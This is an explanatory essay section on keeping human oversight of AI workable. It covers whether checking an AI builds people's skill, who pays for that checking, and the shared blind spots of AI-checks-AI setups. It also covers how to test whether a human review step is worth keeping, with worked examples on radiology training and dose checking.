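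### When checking an imperfect AI teaches something

If people learn from checking an AI, ordinary work could maintain some of the skill they need to oversee it. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) describes when this learning should happen. The theory concerns people who judge whether evidence supports a claim, with an AI's verdict available, and who then always receive a correct explanation from another source.

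Suppose the claim is that a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise, and the only trial tested trained athletes. The AI correctly rates the evidence as insufficient. Someone who trusts it can copy that verdict without reading about the trial. But if they are asked which change to the trial would alter the verdict, they have to work out that it tested the wrong people. Trattner predicts that people remember the rule because they made this check, whatever their reason for checking. Telling people that the AI sometimes errs should therefore help them learn when they could otherwise copy its answer, but make no difference when the task already forces them to check.

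The figures below come from simulations, as Trattner collected no data from people. They compare unaided accuracy 90 days after practice with unaided accuracy after practice in which people could copy an AI they believed was always right.

| Change to the practice | Claims checked | Simulated median gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The task requires a check | 100% | 5.8 points |
| The AI errs, and people know its error rate | 57% | 3.6 points |
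| People are told the AI errs, but it never does | 40% | 2.4 points |

The direction of these gains follows from the model's assumptions, and their size depends on parameters nobody has measured. If people learned as much from reading an explanation as from checking, the gains would vanish. Trattner estimates that a study would need about 530 people per condition to show that being told about errors makes a difference of less than 2 points when the task requires a check.

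The theory also excludes the situation that matters most here, everyday work in which nobody notices the AI's errors. Without correct feedback, people can learn an imperfect AI's errors, as happened with the people who learned to misclassify tissue samples. The theory is more useful for designing training, where an instructor knows the right answers and can ask questions that can't be answered by copying.

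### Who pays

These measures cost money every week, while the errors they prevent may never appear in anyone's accounts. In *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*, a Tuck School of Business podcast about a theoretical model, Rob Shumsky explains that employees don't bear the full cost of the mistakes they pass along, so an employer has to pay them to stay engaged. When an AI is usually right but sometimes wrong, improving it can reduce profits, because employees become more tempted to stop checking and the firm has to pay more to keep them checking. Cheap retraining can also backfire if people put in less effort because they expect to catch up later.

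An employer that pays for training may also lose the trained worker to a competitor, although firms that compete for staff may have reason to offer jobs that build skill. A legal minimum amount of practice, like the one for reactor operators, avoids part of this problem because no firm can save money by skipping it.

The harm from neglecting juniors comes later. Suppose a hospital has 20 senior radiologists, two leave each year, and a replacement takes six years to train. It needs 12 people in training at any time. If it gives the routine scans to AI and stops taking trainees, it saves money immediately and has no shortage of seniors until the last trainees have qualified. Anyone who starts training then will need another six years. If the hospital instead kept its trainees but let them read only scans the AI had already marked, the problem would be harder to notice, because the number of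 seniors would stay the same while fewer of them could read a scan alone.

An organisation can be slow to add senior decision-makers even when it finds more people to do the first check. Gan and Gan report that submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose by 59.8 percent between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled after the conference began requiring many authors to review. The number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help make decisions, rose by only 31.9 percent, so each had about 14 submissions instead of 12.

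### Letting a second AI do the checking

A second AI can check every output at little cost and doesn't get tired, so an organisation could use it instead of training people. How well this works depends on whether the two systems make the same mistakes. Models tend to share more errors with each other than with people, and Gan and Gan point out that a second model can even share a human reviewer's mistakes if both consult the same faulty source.

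Suppose one AI recommends doses and a second AI checks them. The first makes 200 errors in 10,000 recommendations, and 60 of those errors come from an outdated dosing table that both AIs use. The second AI catches none of those 60, but it catches 90 percent of the other 140.

| | Second AI catches 90% of the other errors | Second AI catches 99% of the other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 126 | 139 |
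| Errors missed | 74 | 61 |
| Share of all errors caught | 63% | 69% |

Making the second AI much better at its job removes only 13 of the 74 missed errors, while giving it a different, correct table could remove most of the rest. An organisation choosing a second AI should therefore ask where each system's data come from, as well as how accurate each system is.

Someone also has to establish that the second AI works. A third AI could test it, but it might use the same table. The organisation eventually needs answers that don't depend on any of these systems, from outcomes, physical measurements or people who can judge the cases themselves. It may need far fewer people for this than for reviewing every output. A small group of pharmacists could prepare verified cases, test both AIs every month and investigate disagreements, while everyone else stopped checking doses. This is probably the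 best argument for AI checkers, because the organisation could then afford to train and test that group properly. But if both AIs fail, a small group can't handle 10,000 recommendations, so the organisation would still need a way to postpone the work or bring in help.

### When to retire a human check

Organisations should drop some human checks. Suppose reviewers spend two minutes on each of 10,000 outputs, correct 10 of the 200 errors and wrongly change 30 correct outputs. This takes 333 hours and leaves 20 more wrong outputs than the AI would have produced alone. In the same time, experts who couldn't see the AI's answers could spend 40 minutes on each of 500 randomly chosen cases. The AI would be wrong on about ten of those. If the experts recognised eight of these errors, they would correct almost as many as the reviewers did and give the organisation an estimate of how often the AI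 is wrong.

Before removing a check, an organisation should find out whether it adds anything. It can let a random share of low-risk outputs skip review, then compare the final results with and without review against independently verified answers. Ordinary cases may include too few of the rare, serious errors that justify the check, so the organisation should also plant some for reviewers to find. If reviewers miss them because they have 50 outputs an hour to approve, giving them fewer cases might make the check useful again. If they still miss them with plenty of time and no AI answer in view, they need either training or different work.

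The check may also be the only practice that keeps staff ready for an outage, in which case the organisation can replace it with better practice. If the law requires the check, the organisation has to keep the reviewers, but it shouldn't count them as a safeguard when it decides how much else to spend on finding errors.
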